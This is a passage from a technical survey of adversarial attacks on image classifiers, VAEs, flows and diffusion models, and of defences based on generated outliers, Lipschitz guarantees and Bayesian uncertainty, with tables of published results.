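The boundary GAN is barely better than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet. Perturbing latent points improves results greatly on all three photographic datasets. Surrounding each class separately adds little. It is 0.005 better on CIFAR-10, 0.03 better on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 worse on Tiny ImageNet, where the results for perturbed latent points varied by about 0.05 between runs.

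UQGAN's clear lead on Tiny ImageNet comes from adding Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout also raised its accuracy there from 34% to 46%, so some of the gain may reflect a better classifier. A fair comparison would have added dropout to Sensoy and colleagues' method too. On CIFAR-100, training on real outliers worked much better than training on generated ones, so there is still a lot of room to improve the generated outliers.

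The generated images can also improve ordinary classification. On CIFAR-10, UQGAN without dropout labelled 87.3% of familiar images correctly, compared with 82.4% for an ordinary classifier, though it did slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet. Oberdiek and colleagues did not test UQGAN on adversarial inputs, which they list as a limitation. Its training outliers come from an autoencoder's latent space, which leaves out the kinds of pixel changes that attacks exploit.

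### A reject class filled with inverted images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects to classifier-based detection more generally, because uncertainty about an image's class is different from uncertainty about whether it came from the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be uncertain about a blurred image of an ordinary cat but confident that a fox is a dog. Training on generated outliers partly addresses this objection because it teaches the classifier to separate familiar images from those outliers, but the outliers may not resemble other unfamiliar images, such as the fox.

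Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, make the distinction explicit by adding a reject class to the classifier. The class initially contains only random noise. Each of 20 rounds of training then has three stages:

1. Train the classifier on the familiar classes and the reject class.
2. Train a generator to produce images that the classifier assigns to each class, a process known as inversion.
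3. Compute the classifier's uncertainty about these images, and move those above a threshold into the reject class. The threshold is the average uncertainty on the training images plus half a standard deviation.

The outliers therefore come from what the classifier has learned about each class rather than from the edge of the training data. Early outliers look like noise, and later ones increasingly resemble real members of the class.

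Repeated inversion works much better than filling the reject class with noise alone. With it, a CIFAR-10 classifier put 88.2% of house numbers and 83.6% of CIFAR-100 images in the reject class, compared with 25.1% and 39.2% with only noise. The classifier labelled 85.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it cannot have rejected more than 14.5% of them. The CIFAR-100 result is unusually good, since many detectors are close to chance at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

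The images that the reject class misses are harder to detect. Suhail and colleagues tested four standard detection scores on images of house numbers that a CIFAR-10 classifier had misclassified as familiar objects. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the scores had false-positive rates between 58% and 91%. Their headline claim of near-perfect detection refers to classifiers trained on MNIST or FashionMNIST, with the Mahalanobis distance as the score.

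The third stage also misses the images in uncertainty holes, which are meaningless images that the classifier labels confidently. These stay out of the reject class because the stage removes only generated images about which the classifier is uncertain. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) had already proposed targeting such images directly by generating outliers about which the classifier is confident. Suhail and colleagues did not test adversarial inputs, so it is unknown how easily an attacker could find an image that avoids the reject class.

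### A GAN and an evidential classifier against attacks

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), by contrast, is built to detect adversarial inputs. It combines a GAN with an evidential classifier, but the GAN does not supply outliers on which the classifier should be uncertain. The GAN's discriminator learns to sort images into six categories, one for clean images and five for different kinds of attack. A separate stage makes ten altered copies of the input, for example by flipping or blurring it, and computes five measures of how much the predictions and internal features change. The evidential classifier turns these measures into a category and an uncertainty u, with K = 6.

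The table gives the AUROC for each kind of attack on Tiny ImageNet. Patch attacks alter one small region, functional attacks change properties such as texture, and geometric attacks rotate, shift or warp the image.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.961 |
| PGD | 0.942 |
| Patch | 0.910 |
| Functional | 0.894 |
| Geometric | 0.883 |

The AUROC was 0.865 on a combination of PGD and geometric changes that was absent from training. The overall AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.875 without the GAN, and to 0.858 when ordinary class probabilities replaced the evidential output, the largest drop from changing any one component.

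How the system achieves this is unclear from the description. Boughdiri and colleagues write that they trained the evidential classifier only on clean images, which would give it no examples of the five attacks it has to identify. They also describe the GAN as a filter, but their algorithm computes the GAN's result and then doesn't use it in the final decision.

The attacks were not adaptive. The attacker had full access to the image classifier but did not try to keep the five instability measures low or to produce evidence for the "clean" category. Boughdiri and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. An attacker could average gradients over many altered copies of an image to find a change that gives nearly all of them the same wrong label. The resulting image would score as stable on AEGIS's measures, and the evidential classifier would probably assign it low uncertainty.

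## Adversarial inputs to generative models

An attacker can slightly change an image to make a VAE reconstruct a different one, much as an attack on a classifier makes it give the wrong label. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) distorted a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman until an ordinary VAE reconstructed a face much like magazine editor Anna Wintour's.

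Such an attack does harm when somebody relies on the encoding or the reconstruction instead of the original. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) describes a hypothetical VAE that compresses documents. The sender approves a harmless contract, but the recipient's decoder reconstructs a different one. Some systems use a VAE to protect a classifier, and fooling the encoder may fool the classifier too.

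### How a small change moves the encoding

Let x be the original image, x_t the image the attacker wants the VAE to reconstruct, and d the change to x. The usual attack looks for a change that makes the two encodings match:

$$\min_d\ \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x+d)\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\right) + C\,\|d\|$$

The decoder receives only a latent point, so an altered image with the same distribution of latent points as the target also has the same reconstruction. C sets how much distortion the attacker accepts. A second type of attack compares the reconstruction itself with the target. An attacker with no target can push the encoding as far as possible from its original position, as in the encoder attacks that Glazunov tried to detect.

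Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, approximate how far a small change d to an input x moves its encoding as ‖Jd‖, where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at x. The largest singular value of J is the most the encoder can stretch a small change in any direction. If it is 50, a change of length 0.1, which is invisible on a small image, can move the encoding by 5, or five standard deviations of a prior with standard deviation 1. Random noise of the same length mostly points in other directions, so a VAE can be robust to noise and still be easy to attack.

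Ordinary training can leave a VAE sensitive to small changes in its input. Willetts and colleagues consider a VAE whose encoder adds almost no noise, so that each training image occupies its own tiny region of latent space. The decoder can then act like a lookup table, mapping neighbouring latent points to very different images. A small change to the input can greatly change the encoding, and a small change to the encoding can greatly change the decoded image. An attacker can also exploit the gaps between the regions, which are much like the latent holes where Glazunov places adversarial inputs.

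### Measuring resistance

The success of a reconstruction attack is a matter of degree, so Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran each attack with 51 values of C and plotted the output's distance from the target against the amount of distortion added to the input. They rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve. An area near 0 means small distortions bring the output close to the target, and an area near 1 means the attack makes little progress.

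They compared ordinary VAEs with DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds an image over several steps and uses attention to select which part to work on. The table gives the average area over digits, house numbers and faces, with 20 pairs of images from each dataset.

| Model | Attack on the encoding | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 0.27 | 0.33 |
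| DRAW, 1 step | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 0.95 | 0.47 |

DRAW looks almost immune in the first column, but much less so in the second. Without attention, it resists output attacks no better than an ordinary VAE. The lower number in each row is the fairer measure because an attacker can choose the method. On that measure, full DRAW scores 0.47, compared with about 0.25 for the ordinary VAEs.

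The 0.95 may also reflect the attack's optimiser more than DRAW itself. If an autoencoder reconstructs well, gradually blending the original into the target traces a roughly diagonal line, with an area of about 0.5. An attack that does much worse than blending has probably missed good solutions that exist.

None of these attacks reproduced the target convincingly without visible distortion, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are harder to attack than classifiers. Three years later, Kuzina and colleagues had more success against NVAE, a hierarchical VAE with many layers of latent variables that produces much sharper faces. They altered photographs to match the target only in the top layers, which control the general content of the picture. When they matched the top two layers, the altered photographs had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means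 identical. Their reconstructions had a similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 to the original's. The reconstructed faces took on the target's hairstyle, smile and head direction. The test used only 45 altered images.

The same experiment suggests that such attacks may be detectable. Kuzina and colleagues computed a version of the likelihood bound that takes the lower latent layers from the prior instead of the encoder. Under this score, the altered faces were less likely than real ones for every choice of layer. However, the attack was not designed to keep this score normal.

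They also attacked β-VAEs, which multiply the KL term in the training objective by β. A larger β pulls the encoder's distributions towards the prior, which was supposed to make attacks harder. On clothing images, it reduced how far an attack moved the encoding, but the reconstructions still looked more like the target than like the original. Distance in latent space is therefore a poor measure for comparing robustness across values of β, because β also changes how much a given distance affects the decoder's output.

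### Attacking the decoder directly

When the encoder and decoder are in different places, an attacker may be able to alter the latent code sent between them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) studies this case. The attacker starts from a latent point z₀ and looks within a distance ε of it for the point that changes the decoded image most, or brings it closest to a target.

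The attacks worked on VAEs trained on digits, clothing and faces. At ε = 1, one standard deviation of the prior, they could turn a digit into an almost black image. Training the decoder on altered latent points helped against attacks of about the strength used in training (ε = 0.05). The retrained model did worse than the ordinary model against much stronger attacks on one of the two measures of image quality.

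Lu and Chen also report that deterministic autoencoders, which encode each image as a single point, resist these attacks better than VAEs, but the evidence is weak. On one measure of resistance, where higher is better, the deterministic version of a model scored 0.049 on digits and the VAE scored 0.043. On faces, the two were nearly equal. The same type of VAE had scored 0.069 in an earlier comparison with the same stated settings, so the variation between experiments is larger than the claimed advantage.

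They also tested β-TCVAEs, which penalise statistical dependence between latent coordinates. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1 to 50 lowered resistance to latent attacks by about 14%, even though this penalty is one of the main proposals for protecting the encoder.

### Smoother encoders

Willetts and colleagues made that proposal. They add a penalty on the total correlation,

$$(\beta-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

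where q(z) is the distribution of latent points over the whole dataset. The penalty is zero if the coordinates are independent. In practice it also widens the clouds around individual images, so that they overlap. The decoder then has to produce similar images from neighbouring points, which removes the lookup-table behaviour. A β-VAE has a similar effect but loses more reconstruction quality.

Their strongest model, the Seatbelt-VAE, applies the penalty to a hierarchical VAE whose decoder uses every latent layer. The penalty did not help when the decoder used only the bottom layer, and they suggest this is because an attacker then needs to control only that layer. With the largest penalties, the attacker's final mismatch between encodings grew by a factor of about ten million, but the negative log-likelihood of the target image, which is closer to what a user would notice, only doubled.

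The most practical test used a classifier that takes the VAE's encoding as input. The table gives the classifier's accuracy before and during an attack.

| Model | House numbers, before | House numbers, attacked | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The Seatbelt-VAE keeps much more of its accuracy, though its initial accuracy on CIFAR-10 is lower. The evidence for the single-layer version, the β-TCVAE, is weaker. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) trained their own β-TCVAEs on other datasets and found no consistent improvement over an ordinary VAE.

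### Guarantees

In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) prove a limit that holds for every possible attack up to a certain size. They fix the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. Glazunov later fixed the encoder's Lipschitz constant to keep its outputs in a bounded region.

A VAE draws its latent points at random, so the guarantee has to be about probabilities. It states that, with probability greater than P, the reconstruction of the altered image lies within a distance r of the original reconstruction. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant a, the encoder's mean has constant b, and every cloud has the same fixed spread σ, this holds for any change shorter than

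$$R = \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-P)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\,\|\sigma\|^2}$$

A second formula sometimes gives a larger R. All these quantities are known before training. Smaller constants give a larger R, but constants below about 5 make the reconstructions much worse, and constants above about 10 leave the VAE no more robust than an ordinary one.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Barrett and colleagues tested it with r = 8 and P = 0.5. With both constants at 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, R is 0.22, which on a 784-pixel digit is a typical change of about two of the 256 brightness levels per pixel. Even for an input change this small, the guarantee allows the reconstruction to change by 8, or about 29% of the full brightness range per pixel, and by more than that almost half the time. With both constants at 10, R falls to 0.05. The constrained VAEs still resisted real attacks better than ordinary VAEs,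 and by more than the formula guarantees.

### Correcting the encoding afterwards

An attack may fool the encoder while barely changing which latent points could have produced the image x. The exact distribution of those points, p(z|x), is proportional to p(x|z)p(z). Kuzina and colleagues proved that if this distribution varies smoothly with x, very small changes to x hardly change it. The encoder only approximates this distribution, and the attack exploits the places where the approximation is bad.

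Their defence uses HMC to correct the latent point, starting from the encoder's output, without changing the trained VAE. Glazunov's sorting algorithm uses the same step to tell encoder attacks from unfamiliar images. The table gives results for attacks that change each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range. Similarity is measured between the reconstructions of the original and altered images, and accuracy is that of a simple classifier that takes the latent point as input. Each cell gives the result without HMC, then with it.

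| Dataset | Similarity, attacked | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.76 | 0.08 → 0.25 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
| Coloured MNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.04 → 0.16 |

HMC repairs reconstructions well on both digit datasets and less well on clothing. It helps the classifier much less and greatly reduces its accuracy on unattacked images, presumably because the classifier learned from the encoder's outputs and HMC moves the points away from those outputs. The paper's claim that the defence does not harm performance on ordinary inputs therefore holds for reconstructions, which improved, but not for classification.

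In earlier published results, methods that train the encoder to be smooth reached 73% to 94% accuracy on coloured digits under attacks of the same size. Their reconstruction errors were about five times those of an ordinary VAE, though Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in those figures.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) also slows down every use of the model, since the paper considers up to 1,000 steps per image. In a test, an attacker who knew about the defence and included the HMC step in the attack had much less success. But HMC makes random moves and randomly accepts or rejects them, so gradients are a poor guide for an attack. A better attack might succeed, and the paper leaves stronger adaptive methods to future work.

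### Attacks on a flow's likelihood

A small change to an input can greatly change the likelihood that a normalizing flow assigns to it, even though flows compute likelihood exactly and have no approximate encoder to exploit. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) reports attacks on Glow that lower or raise the likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image of a frog had a negative log-likelihood score of 1.6. After a change of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, it still looked like a frog but scored 150, which marks it as extremely improbable. Another attack raised the likelihood of an image of random noise, altering it until it scored 4.2.

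A Gaussian model shows why a small change to an input can greatly lower its likelihood. Suppose the data vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving away from the mean by 0.1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005 nats in the first direction and by 50 nats in the second. The best attack from the mean always follows the direction in which the data vary least. Images have many such directions because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a little unnatural texture is enough to make an image very improbable.

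Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked examples, reduces this sensitivity. In the Gaussian case, it simply increases the model's variance. Under Pope and colleagues' formulas, doubling the variance in every direction halves the damage an attack can do and lowers the log-likelihood of ordinary data by about 0.14 bits per dimension. Pope and colleagues also trained real flows on both clean and attacked images, which made the likelihood much more stable while keeping it high on clean images.

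An attacker who can raise and lower the likelihood a flow assigns to an image could make any detector based on that likelihood reject ordinary images or accept strange ones. A typicality test, which also rejects inputs that are too likely, would not obviously help, since the attacker could try to give the image a typical likelihood.

### Classifying with generative models

If discriminative classifiers are easy to fool, one alternative is to let generative models do the classifying. A generative classifier learns a density p(x|y) for each class and chooses the class that best explains the input:

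$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\ p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

A generative classifier models the images in each class and labels a new image according to how well each class's model fits it. To make the classifier label a handwritten 3 as a 7, an attacker would seemingly have to make the image look like a 7. If none of the models fits an image well, the classifier can reject it.

Early results suggested that generative classifiers could resist adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) learned a density for each digit and tested the resulting classifier with many attacks, including one designed against it. The classifier was the most robust known on MNIST at the time, and most of the images that fooled it had moved towards the point where a person would also hesitate between the two digits. *Are Generative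 Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) describes VAE-based classifiers that withstood many recent attacks better than ordinary ones, and whose class scores could be used to detect some of the attacks that succeeded. The paper explicitly does not claim robustness to all possible attacks.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) gives a reason for that caution. It constructs a model that fits the data almost perfectly and still misclassifies inputs next to ordinary ones. Take two classes in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image:

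- Class A lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.01, with 1% of its examples spread through the ball inside.
- Class B lies almost entirely in a distant shell, with 0.01% of its examples in the same inner ball.

An input in the inner ball is therefore 99% likely to belong to A. Suppose the model represents B exactly but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. In so many dimensions, the outer shell has about 10¹³ times the volume of the inner ball, so the model gives A hardly any density in the inner ball and assigns inputs there to B with near certainty. Moving an ordinary example of A inwards by 0.01 is enough to make the model assign it to B.

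With these numbers, the model's log-likelihood is only about 0.18 bits per example worse than a perfect model's. Nobody would notice that difference in an image model's test results, where the total runs to thousands of bits. As with the thin regions that Kamkari and colleagues describe, maximum likelihood barely penalises errors where data are rare, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs there. A good likelihood is therefore no evidence that a model avoids this mistake, though the example does not show that real models make it.

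The same research group found that generative classifiers could detect attacks on the handwritten digits of MNIST but not on the photographs of CIFAR-10, as Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) recount in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. They then built a flow-based classifier for ImageNet, with a setting that trades density modelling against accuracy. At one end, it labelled 67.3% of images correctly and needed 4.3 bits per dimension. At the other, it labelled 76.3% correctly, close to the 77.4% of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, but needed 47 bits. A model that gave all 256 brightness levels equal probability would need only 8 bits, so the most accurate versions are very poor models of images.

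The Carlini–Wagner attack needed changes about twice as large to fool this classifier as to fool ResNet-50. Mackowiak and colleagues also tested attacks designed to both fool the classifier and evade a typicality test. Few of the detectors in earlier sections have been tested against such attacks. The typicality test still detected some of them, and evading it required larger changes, but the attacks could still succeed. The classifier was also no more robust than ResNet-50 to ordinary corruption such as blur.

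### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

A diffusion model can classify by the same rule. One adds noise to the image, runs the denoiser once for each class, and chooses the class with the lowest average error. Each image requires many runs, and the number grows with the number of classes. The classification also depends on the random noise, which makes robustness hard to measure.

Diffusion purification, a related method, adds noise to a possibly attacked image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how later tests found the method's early robustness figures too high. An attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps. These gradients take a lot of computation and differ from run to run, so a test can easily use too weak an attack and make the defence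 look stronger than it is. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) likewise notes that adaptive attacks can exploit purification's reliance on randomness. Diffusion classifiers also rely on randomness, so claims about their robustness need to be tested with equally strong attacks.

Recent work also uses diffusion models to train robust classifiers rather than to defend them at test time. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training at that stage. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* adds diffusion-generated images to adversarial training and aligns the classifier's features with the diffusion model's. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and adds no computation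 at test time. The competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training.

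## Whether Bayesian uncertainty reveals adversarial inputs

Adversarial training requires examples of attacks. A Bayesian neural network might offer protection without them, because its uncertainty about an input comes from the ordinary training data alone. If an attack pushes an image away from that data, networks that are plausible given the data may disagree in their predictions. High mutual information would then reveal the attack.

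Smith and Gal treat this as a hypothesis. Measuring an image's distance from the data directly is difficult, because pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look and density models are hard to scale. They use disagreement between sampled networks instead. In Manifold MNIST, the density of images falls as they are attacked, which supports the hypothesis, though only for three kinds of simple digit.

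### What an attack does to the uncertainty

An attacker who wants a wrong label pushes the averaged probability of a wrong class towards 1. This lowers predictive entropy, even if the attacker never considered uncertainty. It also lowers the upper bound on mutual information, which cannot exceed predictive entropy.

The same inequality also helps the defender, because the averaged prediction cannot be confident if the sampled networks really disagree about an image. The theorem about idealised networks is based on this fact. To evade detection, an attacker must therefore find an image, close to an ordinary one, on which nearly all the plausible networks make the same mistake. There is reason to expect that such images exist, since Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that an image made to fool one network often fools another, even when the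 two learned from different data.

A detector can still work when mutual information has a low upper bound, because it only has to rank altered images above ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary photograph has an entropy of 0.05 bits and a mutual information of 0.01, while an altered one has 0.04 and 0.03. The altered photograph ranks higher on mutual information, as it should, but lower on entropy. Smith and Gal reported this pattern on real photographs.

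### The evidence in favour

They took ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and retrained its final part to distinguish cats from dogs. Only this part used dropout, and they made 20 predictions per image. The detector had to separate adversarial photographs from a mixture of unaltered ones and ones with random noise. The table gives results for three attacks that change each pixel by at most 5 of the 256 brightness levels.

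| Attack | Labels changed | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative | 92% | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Fast gradient | 56% | 0.426 | 0.557 |

The network was more confident about the altered photographs than about the others, so ranking them by entropy gave almost exactly the wrong order for the two stronger attacks. Mutual information was the only useful measure, though its score of 0.73 is modest. Smith and Gal acknowledged that attacks could still succeed against dropout with invisible changes. They blamed dropout's crude approximation of the posterior and expected better approximations to make networks harder to fool.

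Gal and Smith tested that expectation with HMC on Manifold MNIST. They used the momentum iterative attack and counted how often it changed the label.

| Largest change per pixel (share of brightness range) | HMC, attack | HMC, noise only | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

At the larger size, the attack changed the HMC network's labels only nine percentage points more often than random noise did. As the attack grew stronger, the average entropy of the HMC network's predictions on attacked images rose from 0.47 to 0.59, while the ordinary network's fell from 0.45 to 0.03. This matches the hypothesis. A real drawback is that the HMC network was also much less stable than the ordinary one under random noise.

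Pooling dropout networks also improved detection. On images of cats and dogs, with a different classifier, mutual information detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five.

### Attacks designed to evade dropout

Carlini and Wagner had already examined ten detectors, including one by Feinman and colleagues that uses dropout. This detector repeats the prediction for each image (30 times in this test) and flags the image if the results vary too much. The detector caught 75% of altered MNIST digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker did not try to evade it.

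The first attempt to evade the detector failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. That result alone would have made the detector look fairly robust. The second attempt aimed to make many sampled networks give the same wrong label, and it evaded the detector 98% of the time.

Evading this detector required larger changes to the images, which is why Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. On MNIST, the average distance between the original and altered images rose from 2.05 to 3.68, at which point people begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1. That is a typical change of about 5 brightness levels in each of an image's 3,072 values, which is still invisible. The "partial exception" that Smith and Gal cite from this survey therefore means that attacks had to change the images more, not that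 they failed.

Evading the detector takes extra distortion because the image must fool nearly all the sampled networks, which is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. Images made this way for one MNIST network also fooled a second network, trained on a different part of the data, 90% of the time. Disagreement among the sampled networks therefore reveals attacks that exploit mistakes specific to one network, but not attacks that exploit mistakes the networks share.

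Carlini and Wagner also found evidence against the premise that attacked images lie away from the data. Another of the ten detectors estimates how densely training examples surround an image in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images lay in a denser region than their originals. A third detector separated attacked digits from ordinary ones, but only because attacks tend to change border pixels that are black in nearly every MNIST image. The same measurement showed no difference on CIFAR-10. Results on digits, including those from Manifold MNIST, may therefore not carry over to photographs.

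### Errors in the cats-and-dogs test

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind Smith and Gal's test and found three errors:

- Some layers rescale their inputs using an average and a spread, which should stay fixed after training. The code recomputed them for each batch. Since unaltered, altered and noisy photographs went through separately, these statistics could reveal which group an image came from.
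- Pixel values ran up to 255, but the code cut the noisy photographs off at 1. This left them nearly identical to each other, with very little epistemic uncertainty.
- The attack code converted the network's outputs to probabilities twice, which made the attack weaker.

The second error alone could account for the headline result. Suppose half of the images that should pass were noisy and all of these scored below every altered photograph. If the overall AUROC were 0.73, the AUROC for telling altered photographs from unaltered ones would be 0.46, which is slightly worse than guessing.

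After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues found no sign that uncertainty revealed adversarial inputs. Rejecting the most uncertain images either left accuracy on the rest unchanged or lowered it, and mutual information did no better than entropy. A stronger attack, aimed at both the label and the uncertainty, cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector. They did not recompute the AUROC of 0.73 or re-examine Gal and Smith's ensemble, which used the same experimental set-up and may share some of the errors.

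Similar mistakes had inflated other results. Carbone and colleagues had reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under a strong attack, and that a network trained with Bayes by Backprop kept 93.8%. The corrected figures were 2.2% and 0.07%. In the original code, very large outputs had caused numerical errors that made many gradients zero, so the attack could not use them to alter the images. Carbone and colleagues also argue theoretically that, with unlimited data, the gradients of the averaged prediction vanish on the data. Feng and colleagues do not dispute this argument, but say it does not seem to explain how real networks behave.

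### Four approximations under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four ways of approximating the posterior: HMC, dropout, Bayes by Backprop, and function-space variational inference (FSVI), a newer method that works with the functions a network can represent instead of its individual weights. The attacker had full access to the networks and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10.

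On adversarial inputs, the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.26% to 0.57%. The other three Bayesian networks also ended below 1%, and an ordinary network ended at 1.1%. On FashionMNIST, accuracy fell to between 5% and 7% for the Bayesian networks and to 8% for the ordinary one. The Bayesian networks were therefore no more accurate than the ordinary network under attack.

A wrong label does less harm if it comes with high uncertainty. To test how well uncertainty identifies attacked images, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones, and computed the accuracy on the rest. They averaged this accuracy over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. The resulting average selective accuracy is 50% if uncertainty is no better than random, assuming the classifier gets all the ordinary images right and all the attacked ones wrong.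 They give a minimum of 12.5%, when the detector rejects every ordinary image before any attacked one, and a maximum of 87.5%.

Accuracy follows a curve as images are removed, not the straight line that those two limits assume. For example, if a perfect detector has removed a quarter of the images, all of them attacked, two-thirds of the rest are ordinary, so accuracy is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. The true limits are about 15% and 85%, so some of the lowest results below are as bad as they can be.

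The table gives average selective accuracy in percent. The first number in each cell is for an attack that targets only the label, and the second is for one that also targets the uncertainty.

| Approximation | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 / 60.2 | 47.7 / 41.3 | – |
| Dropout | 24.6 / 27.3 | 31.9 / 28.9 | 22.9 / 19.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 35.3 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 24.9 | 19.8 / 19.9 |
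| FSVI | 38.8 / 17.5 | 30.9 / 24.2 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

Attacking the label alone pushed dropout, Bayes by Backprop and FSVI far below 50%. Their uncertainty was lower on attacked images than on ordinary ones, as expected from the argument about entropy, so a filter based on uncertainty would have rejected mostly ordinary images.

HMC is the exception on MNIST, where it stayed above random, at about 60%, even when the attacker targeted its uncertainty. Feng and colleagues overlook this weak detection when they state that all the methods fail. On FashionMNIST, HMC also fell below 50%. On both datasets it still did better than the approximations that need less computation, which fits Gal and Smith's view that a better approximation of the posterior gives better uncertainty estimates.

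By contrast, the four networks had selective accuracies of 75% to 89% on MNIST against the fast gradient sign method, partly because this attack left some images correctly labelled. Several of the detectors in earlier sections were not tested against any stronger attack.

Feng and colleagues used predictive entropy throughout, which leaves a gap in their test because the case for Bayesian detection rests on mutual information. They say they chose entropy because they had found no advantage in epistemic uncertainty, but the comparison they show is for the dropout network on cats and dogs. Networks sampled with HMC may differ more, and mutual information might rank images somewhat better than entropy does.

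### Hiding unfamiliar images

Uncertainty estimates also flag unfamiliar images, and an attacker may want such an image to pass as familiar. Feng and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They counted an error whenever the network accepted an unfamiliar image. The attack altered only the unfamiliar images and targeted only the uncertainty. The table gives average selective accuracy (%) before and after the attack. In each heading, the familiar dataset comes before the arrow.

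| Approximation | MNIST → FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST → MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9, then 47.2 | 77.6, then 45.1 | – |
| Dropout | 83.9, then 20.0 | 77.1, then 21.4 | 77.5, then 15.3 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.9, then 18.0 | 75.3, then 16.8 | 79.2, then 15.3 |
| FSVI | 84.1, then 15.5 | 76.8, then 15.2 | 80.5, then 15.2 |

Before the attack, detection was close to perfect on MNIST and good on the other two datasets. Afterwards, the CIFAR-10 networks were more uncertain about nearly every in-distribution photograph than about any of the altered house numbers. HMC again held up best, but its detection was still slightly worse than random. Kopetzki and colleagues had found the same weakness in Dirichlet classifiers. A high AUROC on unaltered out-of-distribution images therefore doesn't show that a detector will catch images altered by an attacker.

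### Why the two HMC experiments disagree

An attack changed about a third of an HMC network's labels in one experiment and nearly all of them in the other. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Manifold MNIST experiment | MNIST experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Three digits, decoded from two latent coordinates | Ten handwritten digits |
| Largest change per pixel | 0.2 of the brightness range | 0.3 of the brightness range |
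| Target at each step | One newly sampled network | The average of ten sampled networks |
| Result | 32% of labels changed | Accuracy of 0.57% |

The size of the change is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A change of 0.2 fooled the ordinary network in Gal and Smith's experiment 97% of the time, and a change of 0.1 reduced Feng and colleagues' HMC network to 6.7% accuracy on FashionMNIST. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller changes and saw no marked advantage for Bayesian networks, although the results varied a lot with the random seed and training settings.

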